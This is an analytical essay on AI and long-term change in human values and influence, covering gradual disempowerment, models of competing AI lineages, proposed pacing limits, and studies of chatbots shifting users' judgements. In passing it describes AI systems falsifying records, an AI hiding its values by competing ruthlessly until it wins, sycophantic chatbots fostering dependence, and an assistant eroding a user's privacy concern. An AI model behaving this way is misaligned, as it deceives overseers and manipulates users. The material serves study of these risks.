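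Hanson thinks that controlling change would require a world government, which he considers very dangerous. He also fears that a civilization determined to keep its values would never leave the solar system, because it couldn't control its colonies, and would slowly decay. He would rather our descendants spread through the universe and become very weird. But Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist all change except from a few endorsed sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. That would protect a society from drift while still letting it revise its values.

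### Handing over to AI systems that reflect

A 2026 essay for the research organisation Forethought would make AI systems responsible for that reflection. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that people should eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that revise their values in response to moral arguments. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger, distinguishes four possible futures:

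- Humans stay in charge, but their values drift a long way.
- AI systems take charge and fix something close to present human values.
- AI systems take charge without anyone having shaped their values, which then drift towards whatever spreads best.
- AI systems take charge and change their values through careful reflection.

The essay's central argument is a dilemma about whether values will stay roughly the same for a very long time. If they do, that would be like letting the ancient Egyptians impose their values on every later society. If they don't, people can't object to reflective AI systems on the grounds that such systems would change values.

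This inference is too hasty. Everyone who grows old will lose some memories, but people still have reason to avoid a disease that destroys their memories in a year. Even if all values eventually change, it matters which ones change, for what reasons and how soon. Bentham's Bulldog can accept this, since the essay argues that reflection is a better cause of change than competition or chance. But the essay's conclusion then depends on that argument, and the inevitability of change adds little support.

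The essay does set demanding conditions. Before any handover, people should have strong evidence that the AI systems aren't scheming, are good at philosophy, have coherent preferences and don't want to lock in their current values. The systems should also have proved themselves in less important roles, such as running a company. The handover could happen in stages as people became more confident.

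It is less clear that the results would pass Carlsmith's Greeks test. That test depends on what the original people would endorse on reflection, while the essay relies on what AI systems conclude after theirs. Bentham's Bulldog thinks the systems should follow objective moral truths if there are any, and that people's ideal selves would want the same. If there are none, the systems should pursue a compromise between the views that people would reach on reflection. People would have to ask the AI systems whether such truths exist. By then they might be unable to follow the systems' reasoning, so they would need to have judged the systems' philosophical ability correctly beforehand.

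AI systems might also reflect very quickly. A system that worked through a century of moral philosophy in a week could change its values for excellent reasons and still leave everyone else living alongside a system whose values were unfamiliar to them. To reduce this problem, the essay offers a compromise in which humans would keep the solar system and govern it by familiar values, while AI systems decided how to use the rest of the universe. The AI systems would have to honour this agreement through many revisions of their own values. Parfit's Russian chose a wife who kept her old ideals, but the humans would be relying on systems they had selected for their willingness to change.

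## A slow AI takeoff: gradual loss of human influence

People could hand most decisions over to AI systems without deciding to. A company might let an AI system choose its suppliers because its rivals already do, and a ministry might let one draft its regulations to save time. After some decades, people might make few decisions that matter, even though nobody had built a hostile machine. A slow takeoff has advantages, but this possibility counts against the view that it is safe.

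### What a slow takeoff makes possible

A slow takeoff lets people discover mistakes while the mistakes are still small. If an AI system that books freight starts falsifying its records, the company using it loses some money and other companies learn what to look for. The same fault in a system that runs a power grid could kill people. When abilities rise in small steps, engineers can also test each safeguard on a system only slightly weaker than the one it will have to control. After a sudden jump, they would have to rely on safeguards that nobody had tested on a comparable system.

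Institutions also need time to respond. A legislature that takes two years to study a problem and pass a law could do so five times in a ten-year takeoff, using each new law to correct the last, but it couldn't finish even once in a six-month takeoff. People can also withdraw more easily from a change that has only partly happened. For example, a hospital that automated its scheduling last year still employs people who remember how to do it by hand.

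Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues accept part of this case in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They note that society has learned about spam, online radicalization and social media addiction slowly and painfully, and they worry that AI will produce harmful ideas faster than people can learn to resist them. Slower progress would reduce that worry. But they mainly argue that people could permanently lose control of their future even if AI never made a sudden leap and no AI system ever tried to seize power.

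### Why society serves people

Kulveit and colleagues think that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. It is also because these systems have always needed people to function, a cause that is easier to overlook and may matter more.

Workers in the United States have received about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and because the customer has earned money from other useful work. If AI systems did all this work more cheaply, money would no longer go mainly to workers, and companies would have less reason to produce what workers want.

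Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to others. AI may compete with people at nearly every task that requires thinking. A company that kept people in charge would then lose business to one that didn't, so even managers who disliked handing control to AI would have to do it or go out of business.

The early effects might be pleasant. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which wages rise while AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before it takes over the last ones. Anyone who relied on wages as a warning sign would see them rise for years before the collapse.

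People might stay rich during a slow takeoff, perhaps because they own shares or receive a government income, but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In a worse outcome, AI systems would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people would struggle to afford necessities even though the economy looked wealthy.

### A state that stops needing wages

Suppose that a democracy collects 100 billion dollars a year in taxes, 90 billion from wages and 10 billion from the profits of AI companies. As AI replaces workers, revenue from wages falls by 2 per cent a year, while revenue from AI profits grows by 20 per cent a year.

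| Year | From wages (billions) | From AI profits (billions) | Total (billions) | Share from wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 90% |
| 10 | 74 | 62 | 135 | 54% |
| 20 | 60 | 383 | 443 | 14% |
| 30 | 49 | 2,374 | 2,423 | 2% |

The government's total revenue rises every year, and the share from wages never falls by more than about five percentage points in a year. But that share is also what the government would lose in a general strike if the AI systems kept working. A strike would cut off nine-tenths of its income at the start, but very little after thirty years.

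Kulveit and colleagues argue that states expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, willing taxpayers and motivated soldiers. They compare a state funded by AI profits to a rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue. Citizens who pay little tax tend to participate less in politics, and rulers can use the oil money to keep elites and the army loyal. The comparison isn't conclusive, because Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, though it was one before it found oil and it still taxes wages.

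The government in the example could spend its growing revenue on surveillance and automated police. Human soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on crowds, and rulers have to take that into account. If machines replaced most soldiers, the government would have less to fear from a refusal or a revolt. Elections might continue, but ministers might ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to word them.

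People can lose influence without any change in their values. Thirty years into a slow takeoff, citizens could care about liberty as much as they did at the start and yet have no way to defend it. Loss of influence is therefore a separate danger from value change, although people who have lost influence over schools, media and law will also find it harder to resist changes in their values.

### Why one system may not rescue another

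Kulveit and colleagues argue that using the state to correct the economy, or public opinion to correct the state, can move the problem elsewhere. The government in the example could tax AI profits heavily and pay every citizen an income. This would keep people fed and might well be worth doing. But citizens would then depend on a state they used to support, which would give the government more power over them just as they were losing influence over it.

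Citizens could try to protect themselves by deciding more questions in referendums. But this would give more power to whoever shapes public opinion, and that might increasingly be AI systems that write the news and talk to voters. If the government regulated those systems to protect voters, it would gain more control over what voters read.

Companies that profit from AI also have reasons to influence the state and culture. The tobacco industry used its money for decades to shape policy and public attitudes. By year twenty in the example, AI companies supply 86 per cent of the state's revenue, and a large one could get the policies it wants by threatening to move abroad.

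Owning AI companies might give people more lasting protection than working for a wage, but owners need courts and police to enforce their claims. Kulveit and colleagues also mention the English landed aristocracy, who held most of the wealth when the Industrial Revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Ownership may preserve people's income for longer than their influence.

### Ideas that no longer need human carriers

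Kulveit and colleagues describe culture as a competition among ideas, customs and values, which spread when people copy them. Some spread because they help the people who adopt them, as recipes and currencies do, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. But a custom that badly harmed its followers would usually decline as their numbers fell. If each generation of a sect had 20 per cent fewer members than the last, about a tenth of the original number would be left after ten generations.

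AI systems could remove this limit, because they can also write, recommend and repeat ideas. An idea might then spread because AI systems easily process it and pass it on, even if it didn't benefit people. A destructive ideology could keep reaching new audiences after most of its human followers were gone.

Kulveit and colleagues see an early example in Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later AI models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

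Hanson worries that cultures have drifted because competition between them has weakened. AI might make that competition fierce again while changing what it rewards. Slowing cultural change would give people more time to recognize harmful ideas. But it wouldn't restore the old connection between an idea's success and the survival of the people who hold it, so culture could still move away from human interests, though more slowly.

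People might not experience their declining influence as a loss. Kulveit and colleagues point out that many Indigenous cultures in North America are now very creative, with new tools and wider audiences, but have little influence within the states around them. Human culture could similarly flourish in a world shaped mostly by AI systems.

### Would competition still shape values?

Unlike human parents, AI systems may be able to copy their own values exactly, which could make lock-in possible. Competition might then stop shaping values.

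A population's values can change even if none of its members' values do. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, consider AI systems that spend 5 per cent of their resources on helping people and compete with others that spend everything on making more copies. After 50 rounds of copying, the ratio of helpful systems to the others falls to $0.95^{50}$, or about 8 per cent, of its starting value. If the two types began in equal numbers, about 7 per cent of the population would now be helpful, even though every copy was perfect. At two rounds a year, this would take 25 years.

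Competition can only select among the types of AI system that exist, however. Lo and Zhao show that when competition favours complete unhelpfulness, the least helpful type present eventually dominates. If every AI system had the same values and nobody could create one with different values, competition would have no differences in values to select among. But preventing new types would require somebody to control everyone capable of training AI systems. As long as rival companies and countries train their own, new types will keep appearing.

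A far-sighted AI system might also protect its values by waiting to act on them. If it cared about people but foresaw that helping them now would put it behind its rivals, it could compete as ruthlessly as they did and help people after winning. Its values would survive, but people wouldn't benefit from them until the competition ended, and it might never end.

### A model of humans and AI that depend on each other

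Lo and Zhao model when competition would favour helpful AI systems. They divide the AI population into lineages of systems that share the same underlying technology. In each round of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year, a system either devotes a fraction $c$ of its resources to a service to people or uses all of them to reproduce. Lo and Zhao call a system aligned if it provides the service, whatever it may care about.

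With probability $p$, a breakdown hits every system in a lineage at once. People then restore a system that has helped them with probability $s$ and one that hasn't with probability $1-s$. Let $h$ be the ability of AI systems to restore themselves, as a fraction of what human help provides. If people offer no other reward, the share of helpful behaviour that competition favours is

$$f = \frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\,\frac{(1-s)+h}{2s-1}$$

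or zero if the result is negative, and one if it is greater than one. Here $s$ must be greater than one half, so that people favour the systems that have helped them. The first term represents the value of helping people as insurance against a breakdown. The second reduces that value when people restore the wrong systems or AI systems can restore themselves.

With a 2 per cent chance of a breakdown and a 10 per cent cost of helping, the formula gives these results:

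| Chance that people restore a helpful system | AI self-repair relative to human help | Helpful behaviour that competition favours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 20% |
| 95% | none | 15% |
| 85% | none | 0% |
| 100% | one tenth | 10% |
| 100% | one quarter | 0% |

Dependence on people therefore isn't enough for competition to favour any of the helpful behaviour. AI systems in the third row can't recover without human help, but people restore too many systems that did nothing for them. Similarly, the government in the tax example has a reason to serve its citizens if they can withhold something it needs and do so when it serves them badly.

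In Lo and Zhao's model, helpful AI activity makes the human population grow and all other AI activity makes it shrink, so people may die out if AI systems help too little, even though competition favours some help. People are safest when AI systems can't restore themselves at all, because a shrinking human population would then leave AI systems unable to recover from breakdowns.

Pace can decide the outcome in some versions of the model. In one simulation, five breakdowns during the first human generation slow the growth of the AI population. This gives the human population time to grow and offer more help, so helpfulness becomes advantageous and both populations survive. With the same starting point but only one breakdown, the AI population grows too quickly and the human population declines towards zero. Humans avoid this decline in 52 per cent of 1,000 simulated sequences of breakdowns.

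The growth of AI can also be too slow. Checking which AI systems are helpful takes effort, and Lo and Zhao treat the tendency to check as an inherited human trait. While AI matters little to people's lives, those who check spend effort for almost no gain. If this lasts too long, too few of them remain for competition to favour helpful systems, even when AI later becomes important.

Slow change can also hide a coming loss. In three simulated cases, people first use their control over AI systems to make helpfulness common, then give up that control. Helpful behaviour averages at least 87 per cent over the next human generation in every case, so anyone who inspected the systems after 25 years would probably conclude that they were safe. Competition eventually lowers it to 48, 38 and 20 per cent, but typically takes between 12 and 45 human generations to get close to those levels. The 20 per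 cent level is below the one third that people need in that example.

Lo and Zhao acknowledge several limits. They assume that systems in the same lineage act independently and, in most of the analysis, that AI behaviour adjusts immediately to whatever competition favours. They stipulate how AI affects the size of the human population instead of deriving it from an economy, and they leave out most of what human institutions do. Unlike the far-sighted system above, their systems don't plan ahead. Nobody knows the right values for the main quantities, so the thresholds show which conditions matter but don't predict what will happen.

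### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that theories of gradual disempowerment leave out too much of society. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the loss of influence worse, but in Jedlička's view they neglect feedback that would slow it. People would discuss what was happening to them, form movements and fight over it. A society that slid towards catastrophe without serious opposition would be unlike most societies in history.

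Jedlička borrows a comparison from the historian Roland, in which a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. People also respond to what they expect, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. The expectation of powerful AI could therefore cause a sudden social upheaval, which Jedlička calls a social singularity, before the technology arrives. If this is right, slow progress in AI doesn't guarantee slow social change, and people might have much less time to adapt than one would expect from the pace of the technology alone.

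Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They argue that people might fail to notice the process and coordinate to stop it, because competition would punish those who held back. A country that gave up the economic benefits of AI to keep its citizens powerful might fall behind countries that didn't. But they think people can still intervene, so they don't regard the outcome as inevitable.

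Jedlička is probably right that there would be conflict, but it might come too late. In the tax example, a general strike in year ten would threaten more than half of the government's revenue, while the same strike in year thirty would threaten 2 per cent. The prospect of protest is a good reason to doubt that people would lose influence smoothly in the early years, but a weaker reason to think they could recover influence they had already lost.

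A different objection is that people never had much control to lose, as the unplanned spread of farming suggests. Kulveit and colleagues can grant this, because their argument doesn't depend on people having steered history. The rulers of early farming states still needed farmers, which limited how badly they could treat them, and a ruler who needed nobody would have no such limit.

Even if every AI system did what its user wanted, people as a whole could become less important. A manager may want a system that cuts costs, and a minister may want one that wins elections. Loyal systems could still help people keep their influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest something similar, with AI delegates that represent people's interests and can keep up with the competition. Loyal systems would help most if people used them to agree on limits that no one would adopt alone.

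### Slowing down on purpose

In late 2026, leaders of AI companies began to propose such limits. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki proposed shared limits on AI development. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits would rise over time, but companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before exceeding each one.

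Such a rule limits step size more directly than pace. Companies could move to the next limit as soon as, but only after, they proved their safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also suggested limiting pace. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), his principles for legislation include a speed limit meant to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

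In a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's article, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He is right that it sets no final limit, since each limit is later replaced by a higher one. His description would be close to accurate if companies judged their own safeguards while racing each other. But the pauses could still be valuable if someone independent judged the safeguards and could refuse permission to continue.

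A limit also needs a measure. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which records how well a model predicts text. If $L$ is the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, then

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A model whose average $L$ (its loss) is 3.0 has a perplexity of about 20, meaning it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely continuations. Reducing the loss to 2.9 lowers the perplexity to about 18. Models with lower perplexity are usually more capable, so companies could agree not to go below a set perplexity until they can better understand and monitor their models.

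In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own figures. But Kaplan points out that perplexity describes a model after the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. It doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to do things like write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan argues that perplexity therefore misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. A company at the limit could make its model far better at research without changing the model's perplexity.

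Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities AI systems need for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of that research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide up their computing power. Anthropic has published a snapshot of its own figures and plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. One snapshot can't show how fast the figures are changing, so the evaluators would have to repeat the measurements often.

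Even a perfect measure of capability would leave much of the problem that Kulveit and colleagues describe unsolved. An AI system can replace people by doing the same work more cheaply or faster, even if it isn't smarter than they are. If every country froze AI capabilities in year ten of the tax example, companies could still replace workers with the systems they already had, and the share of tax revenue from wages could keep falling for years. The same systems could also keep selecting which ideas people see. Limits on capability could make these changes easier to manage, but they don't determine who holds power or what people come to value.

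### How long people can still turn back

Kulveit and colleagues also propose measuring human influence directly, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, and how much of what people read or watch comes from AI. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because companies have more reason to get around a limit when it sacrifices more profit. They also want to strengthen democratic institutions, but admit that nobody yet has a plausible concrete plan for stopping the whole process.

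Measurements help only if people can act on them. Suppose the citizens in the tax example can force the government to change course as long as wages supply at least half of its revenue. They have almost eleven years at the original pace, and would have almost twenty-two at half that pace. A movement that needed fifteen years to recognize the problem, organize and win would succeed only at the slower pace.

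But people may respond to the size of a loss rather than the time that has passed. If most citizens became alarmed only when wages fell to a third of revenue, they would react after about fourteen years on the faster schedule and twenty-nine on the slower one, too late in both cases. To benefit from the slower schedule, they would have to act on an earlier warning or keep some power that didn't depend on their wages, such as control over an army that still needed human soldiers.

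## AI assistants that shift their users' values

People can lose influence to AI systems, and asking AI assistants for advice every day could also change their values. Either could happen without the other. Hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots, some to draft an apology or find out who was right in a quarrel. A single answer rarely changes what anyone cares about, but nobody knows how several thousand answers affect a person's values.

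### Beliefs, attitudes and values

Most studies of AI influence have measured beliefs or attitudes rather than values. A belief is a view about what is true, such as that phone apps sell people's location data. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of a particular thing, such as a law against selling location data. A value is something a person cares about for its own sake, such as privacy. Someone who learns that apps have stopped selling location data may stop supporting the law but still care about privacy as much as before.

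*Who's in Charge?* gives the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might wrongly convince them that the land is only scrub, which would distort a belief. Or they might know about the forest but start to put economic needs ahead of it under pressure they don't notice, which would distort a value judgement. Or they might keep their values but, short of time, submit a public comment written by the assistant that doesn't reflect those values.

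### Bias that grows a little at a time

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested gradual influence in experiments with 1,401 people. In one, fifty people saw each group of twelve faces for half a second and judged whether it was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but participants chose "sad" 53 per cent of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition program on these answers. The program chose "sad" 65 per cent of the time, because favouring the more common answer helps to predict noisy data.

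Another fifty people then judged 300 groups of faces, each time answering before they saw the program's answer. They had chosen "sad" 49.9 per cent of the time when working alone beforehand, and averaged 56.3 per cent with the program, a large effect (0.84 standard deviations). The share of "sad" answers rose from 50.7 per cent in the first block of fifty judgements to 61.4 per cent in the sixth. That is an increase of about one "sad" answer from each block to the next, which hardly anyone would notice.

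When participants saw other people's answers instead of the program's, their bias didn't grow. This was partly because the other people were less biased than the program, and partly because participants trusted AI more. They picked up some bias from a program the researchers had presented as human, but less than from one they knew was AI.

In another experiment, 120 people estimated the percentage of moving dots going right. An algorithm that overestimated by an average of 25 points raised their own estimates by about 2 points. In a follow-up with 50 people who used only this algorithm, the shift averaged 5 points and grew from one block of trials to the next. An accurate algorithm improved people's estimates about as much as the biased one distorted them, yet participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

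Glickman and Sharot also used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, to make pictures of financial managers, and 85 per cent of the pictures showed white men. After briefly seeing such pictures, participants chose a white man as the most likely financial manager from six photographs 38 per cent of the time, up from 32 per cent. Participants who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase. These experiments all measured beliefs, and Glickman and Sharot didn't test whether the effects lasted.

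Some studies have also measured changes in attitudes. In a randomised experiment in 2023, Jakesch and colleagues found that people's views on policy issues shifted after they wrote with the help of an opinionated language model. Tomašev and colleagues cite newer studies of AI persuasion, though these aren't replications. Salvi and colleagues (2025) reported that GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4 per cent of the time when it had basic demographic information about the person. Costello and colleagues (2024) found that short dialogues with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, for at least two months. Both studies are stronger evidence that AI can change people's minds than that a writing assistant does so incidentally. The result from Costello and colleagues also shows that a lasting influence can be an improvement.

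A study by Cheng and colleagues (2026), summarised in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, comes closer to measuring a change in values. It found that flattering chatbots made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict or to repair it, and more inclined to trust and depend on the chatbot. But people may refuse to apologise because a chatbot has convinced them that they were right, even if they care about the other person as much as before.

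### Opinions that go round in a loop

Users also influence chatbots, as they do recommender systems, because companies train new models on what users write. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models this two-way influence. In the model, one AI system and $N-1$ users try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user gathers evidence and reports a conclusion to the AI, which combines the reports and sends back the result. Users treat this result as independent evidence, but it already includes their own evidence, so they count that evidence twice and become overconfident. The AI then learns from their overconfident reports.

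Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight that the AI gives to each user's stated confidence, and $\lambda_2$ the weight that each user gives to the AI's. The group is certain to settle on a false answer if

$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

With 100 users, this happens whenever both weights are above 0.1. If both are 0.2, the product of the two weights and the number of users is 4, so each round quadruples the existing confidence. New evidence arrives only at a steady rate, so it soon has almost no influence, and the answer depends on chance errors in the first few rounds.

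The condition doesn't depend on how long a round takes. Longer rounds would let users gather more evidence in each one, so the final error would probably be smaller, but the group would still become certain of something false. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each voice less weight in a larger group, so the condition may not hold for millions of users.

For evidence about real users, they used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. They arranged the concepts in users' messages as a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Their main measure of diversity is based on the size of the smallest branch that contains two concepts picked at random. They were most interested in concepts about morality, politics or religion.

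The diversity of these concepts fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. After each of three model updates, the trend turned downwards, as one would expect if the new models had learned users' opinions and repeated them. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, updates were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary, because something else could have changed at the same time as the models.

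Diversity of concepts is also a poor measure of values. People can write about fewer moral topics without changing their minds about any of them, and a population's values could change entirely while its messages remained as varied as before.

### Handing moral judgements to a chatbot

In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and three co-authors used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Among other things, they looked for users who let Claude make moral judgements for them, which could cause its values to replace their own. A moderate case might be a user who regularly asks whether they are a good person, and a severe case might be one who says they trust only Claude's ethical guidance.

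Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were severe cases. Typically, the user described a conflict and asked "am I wrong?", Claude called the other person something like "toxic" or "manipulative", and the user accepted that judgment. When the researchers included moderate cases and possible distortions of beliefs and actions, the rate was about 8 per cent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and below 1 per cent in conversations about software.

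They also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, and found them for beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and for actions in 0.018 per cent, but not for value judgements. The lack of signs for value judgements is weak reassurance, because the method relied on signs in the same conversation, such as a user saying "I should have listened to my own intuition". People whose values had changed completely would see nothing to regret, so the method is worst at detecting the most thorough changes.

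In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Users also gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than average. The trend doesn't show that anybody's values were drifting, because different kinds of people may have been rating conversations by the end of the period. But the ratings are a reason not to rely on users' immediate approval to prevent drift.

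### Has anyone watched for long enough?

None of these studies measured the same people's values repeatedly over several years, so none could have detected or ruled out slow value drift. The table also includes the experiment by Teng, Zhong and colleagues, in which brief chats with a chatbot shifted people's moral judgements.

| Study | Longest time it followed one person | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
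| Glickman and Sharot | a few hundred judgements | beliefs |
| Costello and colleagues | two months | beliefs |
| Teng and colleagues | two weeks | moral judgements |
| Qiu and colleagues | up to a year | concepts in messages |
| *Who's in Charge?* | one conversation | signs of delegated or distorted judgement |

The WildChat data covers a year but averages only about five conversations per user. Teng and colleagues came closest to measuring values, but two weeks is too short to show whether small shifts accumulate or fade.

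Longer studies would make slow drift much easier to detect. Suppose an assistant lowers its users' concern for privacy by one point a month on a 100-point scale, and people's answers to the same questions typically vary by 5 points from one survey to the next. A one-month trial would need nearly 800 people with the assistant, and as many without it, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. After a year, the difference would be 12 points, and fewer than ten people in each group would be enough. In practice, people's values also change for other reasons, so a one-year trial might need a few dozen. Researchers would also find it harder to recruit people willing to avoid AI for a year, and to keep the assistant the same while companies replace their models.

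### A thousand people with personal assistants

A simulation can cover thousands of time steps, but its results depend on its assumptions. The July 2026 model by Tomašev and colleagues, in which assistants pull users back towards their past values, simulates 1,000 people. It represents each person's values as a point in a 60-dimensional space. Forty dimensions stand for values that matter throughout society, and the other 20 stand for values that matter only in a local community. Another point represents the values that would best suit current conditions.

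Four forces act on each person. Their values fluctuate slightly at random, move towards the average of their social contacts, move towards the best-fitting values as they learn from experience, and move towards the assistant's estimate of what they value. Leaving out the random part, the change in one time step is

$$\Delta V = w_{soc}(\bar V - V) + w(E - V) + \alpha(M - V)$$

where $V$ is the person's values, $\bar V$ the average of their contacts, $E$ the best-fitting values and $M$ the assistant's estimate. The weights $w_{soc}$, $w$ and $\alpha$ give the strength of each pull.

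Conditions can change through continuous drift, as when a population ages, or through sudden shocks, such as a technological breakthrough. Under drift, a stronger pull leaves users further behind, as the earlier formula for their lag implies. But they can't tell this from how well the assistant understands them. For a single user with the default settings, if conditions move steadily in one direction, the figures are:

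| Strength of the assistant's pull | User's lag behind conditions | Assistant's lag behind the user |
|---|---|---|
| none | 20 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.1 | 40 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.5 | 120 steps | 10 steps |

A user who chose an assistant by how closely it matched their values would find all three equally good.

After a shock, a stronger pull also slows recovery. In one run, a population with a pull of 0.1 adapted quickly to an extreme shock, while one with a pull of 0.5 was still badly adapted when the run ended 120 steps later. Assistants that updated their estimates faster did less harm. Tomašev and colleagues describe the result of a strong pull as value lock-in, but it may only be a long delay, because with a single user and the default settings, the remaining distance still halves about every 89 steps at the stronger pull and every 32 at the weaker one.

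In the model, slow change can also hide the fact that an assistant is out of date. People rely on the assistant with probability $e^{-\gamma d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance between their values and the assistant's estimate of them, and $\gamma$ is 5 by default. If conditions move steadily by 0.002 units a step, $d$ settles at 0.02 and people rely on the assistant nearly all the time. If conditions move by 0.05 units a step, $d$ settles at 0.5 and reliance falls to 29 per cent, which exposes the problem. Flattery can hide it even when change is fast. If flattery made users discount nine-tenths of the penalty for a poor match, reliance in the fast case would be 88 per cent.

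These assistants only pull people back towards their own past values. None of them has a separate aim, such as persuading users to share more data. The model therefore illustrates how assistants could delay value change, but not how they could steer it.

### Simulated people who hardly change

In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (September 2026), Atif, Saha and Choudhury used three language models to play 1,238 personas with ages, jobs, countries and values based on real answers to the World Values Survey. The personas argued in pairs about topics such as the retirement age, and each kept a summary of its earlier discussions. After an average of six conversations, between 1.9 and 6.4 per cent had drifted, depending on which model played them.

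That is less reassuring than it sounds, because by the same strict standard, more than half of the personas failed to express their assigned values in their first two conversations, so the measure of drift couldn't show them losing those values. The measure may also understate change because it compares the first two conversations with the whole history, about a third of which is those same two conversations.

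Simulated stability would be weak evidence about people even without these problems. One language model generates the responses of hundreds of personas, and its tendencies may keep them all steady. Six written arguments also leave out most of what changes people, such as new friends, new routines and getting older. Atif and colleagues don't claim that their simulation reproduces how human values evolve. Their personas also talked to each other, not to an assistant trying to help them.

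### Judging a change by how it came about

Even a long study that found a shift in values wouldn't show whether the shift was objectionable. Nora Ammann, who writes about AI alignment, proposes judging the process of change instead of the resulting values, much as one can judge whether an election was fair without judging the winner. Ammann considers a change more legitimate the more the person directs it and remains able to slow, stop or redirect it.

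Ammann compares people who all come to love jazz. One sets out to appreciate it, as Callard's aspirants do, and could give up at any time. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Finley never sets out to like jazz, but a recommender system keeps suggesting videos about it, and after a few weeks Finley is obsessed. Ammann counts this case as partly legitimate, because nobody forced Finley to watch, but the company designed the system mainly to make money, and such systems can encourage compulsive use. Many AI assistants probably belong in the same category.

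An assistant can also prevent a legitimate change. If it suggests hobbies based only on a person's existing tastes, they may never discover others they could have loved. The workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* makes the same general argument and adds that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how people's values change, so both problems may grow.

One reader of Ammann's posts objects that people's true terminal values, the things they want for their own sake, should never change, and that only instrumental values can change legitimately. If so, a slow change in someone's terminal values is as bad as a fast one. But the reader admits that people are confused about which of their values are terminal, which makes the rule hard to apply. One could say that a new jazz lover always valued beautiful music and has merely found more of it. One could describe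 Elsa's change the same way, so the distinction doesn't explain what was wrong with the cult's methods.

Another reader compares some changes to crossing a hanging bridge, where stopping halfway is dangerous. People might approve of such a change both beforehand and after full reflection, even though they couldn't interrupt it. Ammann grants that a test based on process will sometimes rule out good changes. But nobody knows for certain what a person would approve of after full reflection, and Ammann thinks abandoning the test would risk much worse outcomes.

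Ammann's account and the evidence about chatbots suggest four questions to ask about a shift in someone's values:

- Did they seek the change, or at least know that something was influencing them?
- Could they have stopped or reversed it at a reasonable cost?
- Did it come from reasons that they would have accepted beforehand?
- Did whoever designed the influence profit from the change, whether or not it was good for them?

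### One user's views on privacy

Suppose Ines starts using a personal assistant when her concern for privacy is 80 on a scale of 100. Each month the assistant suggests something small and useful. It offers to read her calendar so it can book appointments, then to follow her location so it can tell her when to leave, and later to read her messages and medical records. She accepts each time, and her concern falls by one point a month. After five years it is 20.

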